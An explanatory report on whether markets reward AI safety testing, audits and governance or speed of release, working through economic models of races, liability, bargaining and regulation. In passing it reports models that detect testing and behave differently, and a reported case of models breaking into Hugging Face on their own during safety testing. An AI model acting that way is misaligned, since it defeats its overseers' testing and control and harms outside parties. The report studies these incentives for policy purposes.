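# Market incentives for AI safety testing, audit and governance compared with speed of deployment

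## What it means for a market to reward AI safety

Before each release, an AI company must decide how long to test. Longer testing may reveal a fault that would have hurt someone, but it also delays income from the product and gives rivals time to release theirs. A market rewards safety to the extent that the company ends up with more money because it tested longer.

Several parties influence whether a market rewards AI safety. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the models. Deployers build another firm's model into their own product or work, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website, and end customers use the result. Outside auditors check a developer's systems, records or controls against a stated standard. Insurers take on part of a possible loss in return for a premium, and investors decide which companies get capital and on what terms. Tomei, Jain and Franklin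 (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurance, auditing, purchasing standards and investors' checks can all turn AI risk into financial risk, which a company will then want to reduce. They do not claim that market forces alone would protect the public. People who never bought a product but can be harmed by it take no part in any of these dealings.

### What testing and oversight cost

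Safety testing means checking, before or after release, whether a system causes harm, lends itself to misuse or acts against instructions. It costs far less than training a model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, reports the cost of one large public comparison of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Testing nine models on nine benchmarks cost about $40,000. Running every test eight times, to check whether the results hold up, would cost about $320,000. The article puts the cost of training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, at $50 million to $100 million.

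Tests for dangerous abilities can cost much more. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a harder cybersecurity test would require his firm to buy unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities may cost millions of dollars a year. Such costs can exclude a university group but are unlikely to determine what a leading developer does.

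Audits and governance are harder to price. Governance is the rules, roles and records a company uses to decide whether and how an AI system may be used. An audit trail is the part of those records that lets someone reconstruct later what a system did and who approved it. The cost is mostly staff time, and it rises with how certain an outsider wants to be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes several levels of assurance, and at the higher ones auditors would monitor a developer continuously, perhaps from inside the company with an employee's access. Governance can also delay a release, because someone with the power to block the finished model has to review it first.

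Testing burdens developers more through delay than through the money they spend on it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for evaluating most of the gravest risks. In practice, the time testers get varies widely. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* compiles the access periods that developers and outside testers have made public. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The evaluator METR received OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, while the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Many developers disclose no access period, so these cases may not be typical. But in July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting days where they used to get weeks.

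A test may delay a release by less than its own length, because other teams can prepare the launch while it runs. If a developer extended testing from three working days to twenty, and none of the extra work could overlap with anything else, the release would slip by about three and a half weeks.

### The developer's comparison

For a company that cares only about its own profit, extra testing pays when

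added sales + avoided private losses > income lost by waiting + customers lost for good.

Private losses are those the company itself bears, such as repairs, refunds, compensation, fines and damage to its reputation. Since an accident may never happen, they count at their expected value, which is the fall in the probability of an accident multiplied by what it would cost the company. Customers lost for good are those who sign up with a rival during the wait and stay there. They are one source of first-mover advantage, the lasting gain from releasing before others. The cost of the tests also belongs on the right-hand side, but it makes little difference at the prices above.

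In a hypothetical case, a finished product would earn its developer $100 million a month after running costs. Another month of testing would cut the chance of a serious accident from 8 percent to 3 percent. Such an accident would cost the developer $1 billion and other people $4 billion.

| | Release now | Test for another month | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income during the month | $100 million | $0 | −$100 million |
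| Expected accident loss to the developer | $80 million | $30 million | +$50 million |
| Expected accident loss to others | $320 million | $120 million | +$200 million |

Waiting saves the developer $50 million in expected losses and costs it $100 million in income, so it releases. Yet waiting would save everyone together $250 million in expected losses, which leaves $150 million even after subtracting the lost income. (That subtraction is rough. If customers spend the month with a rival, society loses less than $100 million; if they go without something they badly need, it may lose more.)

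The developer's arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out four-fifths of the damage. That share is an externality, a cost that falls on people who are not party to the sale. Even a test that removed the risk entirely would save the developer only $80 million, less than a month's income. Counting only its own gains and losses, the developer would wait at most half a month for this particular improvement, while everyone together would gain from a wait of up to two and a half months. Without any new sales, a full month's wait would be worthwhile to the developer only if it bore at least $2 billion of the $5 billion in damage.

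Customers can also close the gap. If the testing brought in a further $60 million from buyers who value it, the left-hand side would rise to $110 million and the developer would wait. These buyers need not care about anyone else's losses. But the margin is small enough that the developer would release after all if the month's delay also caused it to permanently lose $20 million worth of customers to a rival.

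A cautious company might wait even without the extra sales. Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment as RAV = E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is its standard deviation (the spread of possible outcomes) and λ is the company's dislike of risk. In the example, another month of testing lowers the expected return by $50 million but also lowers the standard deviation from about $271 million to about $171 million, so a company with λ above roughly 0.5 would test. Tomei and colleagues expect λ to be low during waves of enthusiasm for AI, when many companies are making this choice. Because E(X) normally counts only private returns, even a very cautious company protects outsiders only where their losses coincide with its own.

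Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus for Anthropic's planned public share sale counts the losses AI could cause shareholders but omits the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. This is a little unfair to the document, since a prospectus exists to inform investors, but it seems right about which losses a company has to weigh. Those losses are also limited, because a company cannot pay out more than it has and can insure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic incident might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. Other people bear any damage beyond what the company can pay, even if the courts hold it responsible.

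The example also assumes that accidents happen after release and that the developer has customers to lose, which is not always true. Axios reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on their own in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing them for safety. Longer testing before release does not prevent harm that happens during the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that some developers, including Safe Superintelligence, do not prioritize outside deployment, and buyers cannot influence a company that sells nothing.

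### When buyers cannot tell

The developer earns the extra $60 million only if customers can tell that it ran the test. The economist George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970) explains what happens when they cannot, with used cars as its main example. The owner knows whether a car is sound, but the buyer does not and so offers a price that suits a car of average quality. At that price the owners of good cars prefer to keep them, so the average quality falls, buyers lower their offers, and more good cars leave the market. In the extreme case trade stops, although buyers and the owners of good cars would both have gained from it. The underlying condition is called information asymmetry, meaning that the seller knows more than the buyer about the quality of the product.

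AI developers choose the quality of what they sell, so here the same problem would show up as less testing. Suppose buyers would pay $120 a month for an assistant that was thoroughly tested and $100 for one that was not, and that thorough testing adds only $15 to the monthly cost of serving each customer. If buyers cannot tell the two products apart and believe that half the sellers test, they will offer $110 for either. A seller who tests keeps $95 of that after paying for the tests, while one who skips them keeps the full $110. Sellers therefore stop testing, buyers come to expect this, and the price settles at $100, even though each buyer would gladly have paid for the testing.

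Much of this applies to AI. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that developers know which safety problems arose during development and how a model did on internal tests, but don't disclose much of this, sometimes for legitimate commercial reasons. Public test scores are a poor substitute. The report describes an experiment in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. A buyer comparing the scores would have seen no reason to pay more for the safer product.

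The problem is in one respect worse for AI than for Akerlof's used cars, because an AI developer, unlike the car seller, may not know what it is selling. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently, and no test covers every use. Opening the developer's files to buyers would narrow the gap between what the two sides know, but neither could tell from the files how the model will act next month. Akerlof pointed to guarantees, brand names and licences as ways for honest sellers to stand out. Outside audits could serve the same purpose for AI, provided that buyers have grounds to trust the auditor.

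### Three things that go by the name of safety

Talk of "demand for safe AI" can mean at least three things, and they have different paymasters.

Reliability is the kind of safety that customers experience directly. If a coding assistant deletes files, or a shop's chatbot promises refunds the shop never offered, the customer bears the loss and can switch to another supplier. Buyers and sellers therefore have fairly similar interests in reliability. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) formally models how a developer can charge deployers more for a model that causes them fewer losses.

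A market can pay well for reliability and still pay nothing for the protection of third parties. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that lets its users create intimate images of people without their consent. The victims bear the harm, but they are not customers. The customer may be the person causing it, in which case a safeguard makes the product less attractive to its buyer.

Finally, regulatory credibility is the ability to show an authority, or a customer's compliance department, that the company followed the rules. A hospital may need this evidence before it can use a product, and may pay for it. The rules determine how much protection comes with the paperwork, since a developer's records can be much better or worse than the test they document.

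The three overlap. A test for leaks of personal data serves the customer, the people in the database and the regulator. But the invented example depends heavily on what the extra month of testing finds. If the testing removes faults that irritate users, the $60 million is plausible. If it stops the model from helping strangers attack a power grid, most buyers would notice no difference in the product, and the developer would have to rely on them caring anyway.

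### What the International AI Safety Reports found

Theory gives several reasons to expect developers to spend too little on safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a review by 96 experts, traces one to the industry's cost structure. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million, while answering a single query costs a few cents, so the leading developer can quickly serve a very large market and leave the runner-up with little. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to cut corners on testing if doing so helps them take the lead. When every firm reasons this way, the result is a race to the bottom, in which each cuts safety because its rivals might, although all would do better if none did. Externalities also encourage underspending, as does delay, because testing must be paid for immediately while its benefit is uncertain and far off.

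The empirical support comes from other industries. Bengio cites the early commercial airlines, some of which skimped on safety procedures when margins were thin. The comparison is loose, and it may make AI developers' incentives for safety look stronger than they are. A crash kills the airline's own customers, and everybody knows whose aircraft it was, so an airline has more to fear from an accident than a developer has from a harm that nobody can trace. Bengio found that direct studies of safety investment in AI were lacking. He also notes that a company can lose its users' trust through a risky release, and that over the long run this might outweigh the short-term pressure to hurry.

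A year later, Bengio and colleagues again wrote that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a developer that holds back a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less careful one. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, setting out how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, though most risk management in the industry was still voluntary. These voluntary frameworks fit poorly with the simplest version of the theory, in which no company moves first, but they do not refute it, since publishing a plan requires a far smaller commercial sacrifice than delaying a release by a month. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on whether such voluntary measures work over the long term, partly because there is too little incident reporting to show how consistently companies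 carry them out.

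## When safer products raise profits

A company that builds on another firm's AI model bears some of the losses from the model's mistakes. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses goodwill and may have to pay a fine. A model that made fewer mistakes would cost less to use, so the agency should be willing to pay more for it, even if its customers never ask about safety. Nikita Tsoy, of the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT, builds a formal theory on this idea in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In the theory, one provider, a developer that sells access to its model, serves several competing deployers.

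### The four stages

The provider decides how much safety training to give the model before any deployer has agreed to buy it. Safety training means collecting or generating examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour and training the model further on them. The provider is investing in making the model safer rather than in testing it, although testers who provoke bad behaviour can supply some of the examples.

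The provider then bargains with each deployer separately over an access fee, having already paid for training. Tsoy uses the standard Nash bargaining solution, in which the two sides divide the gain from doing business together. The provider's share depends on its bargaining power, φ, which lies between 0 and 1. A deployer that walks away runs its business without the model.

Next, each deployer decides how much training to add with its own data. These examples fit its task closely and count in full. P examples from the provider count as only P^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. (P includes the model's original safety as one example, so it is never zero.) A deployer that adds k examples of its own has an effective total of n = k + P^ρ. Its added training helps only itself, unlike the provider's, which reaches every deployer.

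Finally, the deployers compete. Each chooses how much to sell, and its price falls when either it or a rival sells more. What links this stage to the earlier ones is the cost of a unit of output:

c = a + b / n^β

Here c is the deployer's cost per unit, including the average cost of accidents but excluding the provider's fee. Of this cost, a is the part that safety training cannot remove, and b is the size of the part it can reduce. The exponent β sets how quickly the reducible part shrinks as n, the effective amount of safety training, grows. Tsoy takes this form from scaling laws, which are observed patterns in how a model's errors fall as its training data increases.

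Suppose a and b are both 0.2, β is 0.5, and n is 1 for a model with no extra safety training. The unit cost is then 0.4. Quadrupling n to 4 lowers it to 0.3, but quadrupling n again, to 16, lowers it only to 0.25. Because the savings shrink, even a deployer that pays for all its own accidents will eventually stop training.

### Why deployers invest more than suits them

Take two travel agencies whose services are partial substitutes. Tsoy measures substitutability by γ, which is close to 0 for unrelated products and close to 1 for nearly identical ones. With γ at 0.5, and the provider's fee left aside, agency i sells

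q_i = (1.5 − 2c_i + 0.5c_j) / 3.75

where c_i is its own unit cost and c_j is its rival's. In equilibrium the margin on each unit equals q_i, so profit is proportional to q_i squared. The table gives one agency's profit before it pays for any training.

| | Rival's cost is 0.4 | Rival's cost is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Own cost is 0.4 | 0.0576 | 0.0514 |
| Own cost is 0.3 | 0.0860 | 0.0784 |

With both costs at 0.4, each agency earns 0.0576. If one cuts its cost to 0.3, its profit rises to 0.0860 and its rival's falls to 0.0514. More than a fifth of the first agency's gain therefore comes from business taken from its rival and adds nothing to the industry's total profit.

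If the training that brings the cost down to 0.3 is available only as a package, at a price of 0.025, an agency gains 0.0284 by buying it when its rival has not, and 0.0270 when its rival has. Both therefore buy, and each earns 0.0534, less than the 0.0576 it earned before. This is a race to the bottom in reverse, in which each agency improves safety because its rival might, although both would earn more if neither did.

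The agencies' customers gain 0.0312 because the price falls from 0.64 to 0.58, while the agencies together lose only 0.0084. So the agencies invest too much only when judged by their own profits. Tsoy also calculates the level of investment that maximizes "market welfare", which adds the customers' gains to the firms' profits. Deployers exceed that level only if γ²(m − 1) + γ > 2, where m is the number of deployers. When γ is 0.5, this requires at least eight deployers.

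The general rule is that a deployer keeps adding training until the last example saves it no more than the example costs:

βbA / n^(β+1) = λ

Each example costs λ, and A measures how much a deployer's profit falls when its unit cost rises. If the deployers maximized their joint profit, they would use a smaller A, because they would subtract the profit that each deployer's cost cut takes from the others. For the two agencies, the deployer's A is a third larger than the industry's. With β at 0.5, the resulting amount of effective training is about 21 percent above the level that maximizes the industry's profit, but about 17 percent below the level that maximizes market welfare.

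Closer competition does not necessarily make products safer, because it also reduces how much each deployer sells, and a saving on every unit is worth less to a firm that sells fewer units. With two deployers, A falls as γ rises from 0 to two-thirds, then recovers only part of the loss as γ rises further. Two deployers selling unrelated products would each invest more in safety than two close rivals.

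### Why the provider may invest too little

The provider pays the whole cost of its training but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose each of the two agencies wants an effective total of ten batches of training data. A batch costs an agency $80,000 because people have to label its private records, while the provider can generate one for $10,000. With ρ at 0.5, 16 of the provider's batches count as four for each agency, so each agency adds six of its own.

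If the provider went from 16 batches to 64, its contribution would be worth eight batches to each agency. The extra training would cost the provider $480,000 and save the agencies $640,000 together. But with φ at 0.5 and a flat fee, bargaining would give the provider only half of that saving, $320,000, so it stops at 16 batches and the three companies together forgo a net gain of $160,000.

Economists call this a hold-up problem. By the time bargaining starts, the provider has already paid for the training, and the agencies have no reason to reimburse the cost. The agencies would be better off jointly paying the provider to do more, but Tsoy points out that separate negotiations do not lead to such a payment.

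In this example, the provider's underspending on safety training wastes money but doesn't make the final product less safe, because the agencies make up the difference and reach ten batches either way. If a provider serves so many deployers that it supplies all the safety training itself, its decision determines how safe the products are. Whether it invests too little depends on how much of the gain it can capture and on whether the goal is industry profit or market welfare. With ten deployers, γ at 0.5 and flat fees, Tsoy's formulas imply that a provider invests more than the amount that maximizes industry profit if φ is above 0.25, but exceeds the amount that maximizes market welfare only if φ is above about 0.94. Underinvestment therefore looks like the usual case when the goal is market welfare.

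When a provider charges per token, the small unit of text in which providers measure use, each sale costs the deployer more, so the deployer sells less and uses the model less. A subscription that charges a flat sum on top of running costs avoids this, and Tsoy finds that it gives the provider both higher profits and more reason to invest in safety.

When switching between providers is costly, adding rivals lowers a provider's profit but doesn't change its best level of investment in training. A deployer can threaten to switch and so pay a lower fee, but an extra batch of training still raises that fee by as much as before. If a newcomer could enter with equally good safety training, an existing provider with φ at 0.5 and flat fees needs at least three deployers to earn anything.

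### What minimum safety rules do

Regulators can set a minimum for the finished product or for the provider's model. The two agencies reach ten batches without any rule, so a minimum of eight for the finished product changes nothing. A minimum of twelve makes each agency add two more. Tsoy proves that in this theory such a rule never reduces the provider's investment or the total.

A minimum for the provider works differently, because the agencies respond by doing less. If the rule raises the provider's contribution from the equivalent of four batches to seven, each agency cuts its own from six to three, and the product is as safe as before. The rule makes the product safer only when the provider's contribution alone exceeds ten. A moderate rule may still be worth having, since it moves work to the company that can do it more cheaply. Forcing the provider to do more, up to 64 of its own batches,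 raises the three companies' combined profit, though the provider itself earns less.

Strict rules reduce profits. If the required minimum is high, deployers may decide that the model costs more than it saves and stop using it, and a provider may leave the market. Higher fines for accidents increase b, which encourages investment but also cuts into profits. Subsidies for safety training avoid that problem, but taxpayers pay for them. In the theory, dividing existing legal liability differently between provider and deployer doesn't change investment, because the access fee adjusts to cancel the effect. All these results assume perfect enforcement, with audits that measure safety correctly and fines large enough that nobody cheats.

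### When a weak rule makes products less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) also models a provider that invests first and a deployer that builds on its work, but with only one deployer. The two companies agree how to split the revenue before either invests. In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

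Suppose the provider and deployer split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the provider brings safety to 0.25 and the deployer adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.50. Each receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875. Now a regulator requires the deployer's product to reach 0.49, slightly below the unregulated level. The provider can stop investing, because the deployer must reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market. The deployer stays because it still makes a profit of 0.0049. The provider's profit rises to 0.245, while the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

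The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is tiny, but by the same arithmetic a weaker rule can reduce safety further. With a minimum of 0.38, the provider still earns slightly more by investing nothing (0.19 against 0.1875), and safety falls to 0.38, almost a quarter below the unregulated level. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect. Laufer and colleagues also let the companies renegotiate the revenue split once they know about the 0.49 rule. The provider then takes about 88 percent of the revenue and does half the safety work, and safety is again 0.49.

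They prove that in this simple version some weak minimum on the deployer alone lowers safety for every split that leaves both companies with something, while a minimum on the provider alone never does. Minimums for both companies can leave everyone better off. If the provider must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Each company was willing to invest more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the rule gives both that assurance.

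Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the quadratic costs in this earlier work and to its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. Competition is probably the least important of these, since Tsoy's result about minimum rules holds however weakly the deployers compete. The timing of payment seems to matter most. In the theory of Laufer and colleagues, the provider's share is already fixed when it invests, so it collects the same fraction of revenue whoever made the product safe. In Tsoy's theory, the fee is set after the provider invests, so a provider that skimps on training leaves its deployers with higher costs and they pay it less. A minimum below the level that the market would reach anyway therefore cannot make skimping more attractive.

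The result also depends on the cost assumptions. Without a rule, the deployer in the example from Laufer and colleagues adds 0.25 to safety whatever the provider does, so the provider's effort raises the final level of safety. The rule obliges the deployer to make up any shortfall, which lets the provider withdraw. Tsoy's deployers pay a constant price per example and make up the shortfall even without a rule, so a low minimum gives the provider no new opportunity to withdraw.

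Neither arrangement fits the whole industry. A deployer that compares finished models before signing is closer to Tsoy's case. One that commits for several years, on terms that cover models not yet trained, is closer to the other arrangement and would worry more about a weak rule aimed at deployers. Laufer and colleagues note that simple revenue-sharing contracts are not the best available in their setting, so companies might write better ones.

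Both theories also treat safety as a single quantity to which either company can add. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer gives an example that does not fit this assumption well. A company that builds software to summarize doctors' notes can check its accuracy in a clinic and have people review its output, but it cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the underlying model. The model's maker cannot foresee every clinical use. If only one company can fix a fault, the other cannot make up for its neglect, however much it spends. Adapting a model for better performance can also weaken its safeguards, so the deployer may undo some of the provider's safety work. Laufer says the theory does not measure the effect of any existing law. Tsoy's theory does not either, and it has no estimates of φ, ρ or its other quantities from real companies.

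### Which errors the theory covers

Tsoy limits the theory to frequent, low-impact errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The cost formula depends on this restriction. If a chatbot gives bad advice once in every thousand conversations, its deployer can measure the average accident cost per conversation and watch it fall with more training, but the deployer has no such record for a disaster that has never happened.

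The accidents must also cost the deployer money. Tsoy considers products with several safety properties, each with its own value of b and its own training. If a property's failures don't lose the deployer customers or lead to penalties, its b is zero, and profit-seeking companies will spend nothing on it. This applies to harm to outsiders unless a fine or a scandal makes the deployer bear the loss.

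When Tsoy also counts harm to the deployer's own customers, the best level of safety investment can fall. Training makes the product cheaper to supply, so deployers sell more of it. If training cannot remove most of the harm per sale, total harm rises with sales, even though there are fewer accidents per use. This probably describes few real products.

The theory also assumes that deployers know how much safety training the provider has done when they negotiate the fee, so Akerlof's problem does not arise. In practice, large deployers can learn something about safety from their own trials and accident records, but mostly after they have started paying.

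To keep the mathematics manageable, Tsoy also assumes that the deployers are alike and that adopting the model does not let one of them drive the others out of business. The prospect of eliminating a rival might sharply change the reward for investment. The theory also has no release date, so a provider can add any amount of training without reaching the market later than its rivals. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) let firms choose when to deploy and find that competition can push them to deploy too early.

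## When competition punishes delay

"Racing to the Precipice" (2016), an early model of AI development by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, showed how the value of being first can weaken a developer's incentive to be safe. Tsoy's theory leaves out this problem. Three models from 2026 address it, each with a different account of what a slow company loses.

### Release now or test first

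Choi and colleagues imagine two firms, each with a finished AI product that may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, each firm can either release its product or hold it back for testing. The test never flags a safe product, so a firm drops any product that fails. But the test misses some unsafe products, so one that passes may still be unsafe. Release reveals whether a product is safe, because an unsafe one always causes an accident in its first period on the market. The firm then pays damages and withdraws it.

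Firms that release together split the market and the damages equally. If one releases alone and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half the market when its rival enters in the second period.

Suppose a safe product earns 100 per period if it is the only one on the market, and an unsafe one costs 100 in damages. The chance that a product is unsafe is 60 percent, and a test catches 90 percent of unsafe products. A firm that releases first keeps 90 percent of the market. The two competing products are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. These numbers are invented, but they satisfy Choi and colleagues' assumptions.

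A firm without a rival would test first, because it would earn 34 on average by testing and 20 by releasing at once (a 40 percent chance of gaining 200 and a 60 percent chance of losing 100). The table gives the expected profits when there are two firms, with firm A's first in each cell.

| | Firm B releases now | Firm B tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A releases now | 10, 10 | 16, 4 |
| Firm A tests first | 4, 16 | 14.3, 14.3 |

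If A releases alone, it has a 40 percent chance of earning 100 and then 90, and a 60 percent chance of paying 100, for an expected profit of 16. B then gets the remaining tenth of the market if the products are safe. If they are not, B learns this from A's accident and never releases. If both firms test, each expects 20 from sharing a safe market, minus 5.7 for accidents that the tests fail to prevent.

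A earns more by releasing now, whatever B does. If B releases, A earns 10 by releasing and 4 by testing; if B tests, A earns 16 by releasing and 14.3 by testing. The same is true for B, so both release and together earn 20, though they would have earned 28.6 if both had tested. This race to the bottom happens even though neither firm is careless or misjudges the risk, and each would have tested without a competitor.

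The ranking doesn't depend on the 60 percent chance of an accident, which may seem unrealistically high. Using a 5 percent chance of an accident that costs 2,850 instead multiplies every figure in the table by about 2.4 and leaves the firms with the same choice.

The market share kept by the first firm to release matters much more. If that share were between 75 and about 86 percent, A would release if it expected B to release and test if it expected B to test. Both outcomes would be stable, and the firms might race only because each feared that the other would. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. If the share were below 75 percent, each firm would test regardless of what its rival did.

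Even a perfect test would not rule out a race. It would raise each firm's profit to 20 when both test, which would make testing together a stable outcome. But a firm whose rival releases now would still earn 10 by releasing now and only 4 by testing.

Choi and colleagues also find that a race is more likely when firms use similar technology. If the products are unrelated, a firm that waits has a fair chance that its rival's product will fail and leave it the whole market. If the products share a foundation and one is safe, the other probably is too, so a firm that waits will probably face an established rival if its own product turns out to be safe. Many AI products derive from a small number of underlying models, which suggests that the second case is more realistic.

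### When each firm waits for the other

Competition can also make firms wait longer than is in their own interest. Suppose the test catches only 75 percent of unsafe products and the first firm keeps only 60 percent of the market. A firm that releases alone now earns 4, while its rival, which can watch what happens before deciding, earns 16, so each firm would like the other to go first. If both release, each earns 10, but if both wait, as these payoffs lead them to do, each earns about 6.9.

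Each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait and together earn less than 14. They would have earned 20 together if even one had released, because both would have learned from its experience whether the technology was safe. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. They find that, as the chance of an unsafe product rises, firms can go from racing to release to holding back in this way. At still higher risk, no firm wants to release early, and competition makes no difference.

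"Insufficient" here is judged by the two firms' combined profit, which may not match the interests of the public, on whom the product is tested. In the example, if an accident would do more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a safe product does good in one period, society as a whole is better off when both firms wait. Choi and colleagues prove more generally that no firm should release in the first period if the harm is large enough and the two periods count equally.

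Their conclusions also depend on a firm being able to end the harm from an unsafe product by withdrawing it. A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's proposal to reduce first-mover advantage through public support for models with downloadable weights.

### How much a firm should pay for an accident

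When a single firm decides when to release, the right liability is

L = D / (1 + C)

where D is the total harm from an accident and C is the benefit to customers beyond what they pay, with the firm's profit from a safe product set at 1. In words, the firm should pay the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit. If a product earns 100 and is worth another 300 to its users, the firm gets a quarter of the benefit and should pay a quarter of the damage.

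The developer in the opening example, which bore $1 billion of a $5 billion accident, could be right to release. If its customers gained four times as much from the product as it earned, a month's delay would cost society $500 million in benefits and save $250 million in expected losses. One-fifth would then also be the right share of the damage for the developer to bear. If customers gained less, it should pay more. If a product helps a few users and endangers many strangers, its developer should pay for nearly all of the damage.

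The rule also aligns two firms' joint interests with society's, but each firm can still gain by taking the other's customers. The firms would still race even if the table's damages of 100 were correct under this formula. Raising the damages to just over 120 would stop them, because each firm would then prefer to test regardless of what the other did. A court could in principle set damages at that level, but it would need to know a lot about the market, and the threat would not deter a company that could not pay.

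Choi and colleagues would rather reduce the advantage of going first and the similarity between products, for example by giving academic researchers more access to computing power and data. They concede that governments may have few tools for this. If so, they see a case for direct rules on release, such as those in the European Union's AI Act.

### More firms, less safety

The two firms above choose only when to release. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that choose how to divide their resources between speed and safety. They are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Resources devoted to speed raise a firm's chance of building AGI first, while those devoted to safety slow the firm down but lower the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe.

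If a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. A plausible reason is that safety work benefits a firm mainly if that firm wins the race, which becomes less likely with every rival, while speed improves its chances. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to reach AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it joins the race, so it may as well try to win.

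In a hypothetical case, four firms can race to build AGI. The winner gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, but every firm loses 150 if there is one, and the probability of catastrophe is 50 percent. Winning therefore has an expected value of −25, so a firm with no rivals would not build AGI. Now suppose that three firms are already racing and that the probability of catastrophe is 48 percent if the fourth stays out. Staying out gives the fourth firm an expected loss of 72. Joining raises its expected loss from a catastrophe to 75, but also gives it a one-in-four chance of winning, which is worth 12.5 because there is a prize only half the time. Its total expected loss is then 62.5, so it joins, even though all four firms would be better off if none of them raced.

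This is one explanation for why some executives warn about the technology while spending billions to build it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm may support industry-wide regulation out of self-interest, because rules that also bind its competitors let it keep up without sacrificing safety.

More computing power for each firm always brings AGI closer, but its effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, it can make AGI safer because they use some of it for safety. Above the critical number, it makes AGI more dangerous. Restricting access to chips could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry.

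A firm can sometimes slow its rivals by committing to a slower and safer course. The rivals then have less reason to hurry, and a safer race can leave every firm better off. But the rivals have to believe the commitment. The firm could gain by speeding up again once they have slowed down, so an announcement that it can reverse next quarter gives them little reason to slow down. A government project that puts safety before speed could have a similar effect on private developers.

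More competitors may not mean more danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. Danger arises once there are at least two players, but adding more makes the players less reckless. The effect of market structure therefore depends on how the danger arises, and nobody has measured which account of the danger fits AI better.

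### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a longer race numerically. Three labs begin with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research, which makes its AI more powerful. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, so each lab decides only how much to devote to capability research, which determines its speed.

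A catastrophe at any one lab destroys what all three have at stake. Otherwise, each lab keeps the value of its business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth three times as much. A lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

Gan compares three labs that race with the same labs under a common rule, which holds them all to the share of computing power for capability research that maximizes their joint payoff. When they race, the labs put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the rule, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent.

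To explain the gap, Gan works out how much safety a lab demands in return for one more month of delay. Delay is useful in the model because safety research continues in the meantime. Under the common rule, a month only has to make up for receiving the payoff later, which Gan values at r = 0.25 percent a month. The labs therefore keep slowing down for as long as another month lowers the total hazard (roughly, the monthly risks of catastrophe added together) by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab demands much more:

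N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, κ measures how strongly a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry has at stake.

The N × r term comes from the shared hazard. A lab that slows down alone bears the full loss from its delay but removes only a third of the industry's danger, so each month of delay must achieve three times as much, or 0.75 percent, to seem worthwhile. The rest comes from the contest for commercial leadership, because a lab that waits improves its two rivals' odds of winning. With κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, this adds 7.5 percent. The total is about 8.3 percent, 33 times what the common rule requires.

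| | Reduction in hazard needed for a month's delay | Computing power for capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race with both forces | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Shared hazard only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
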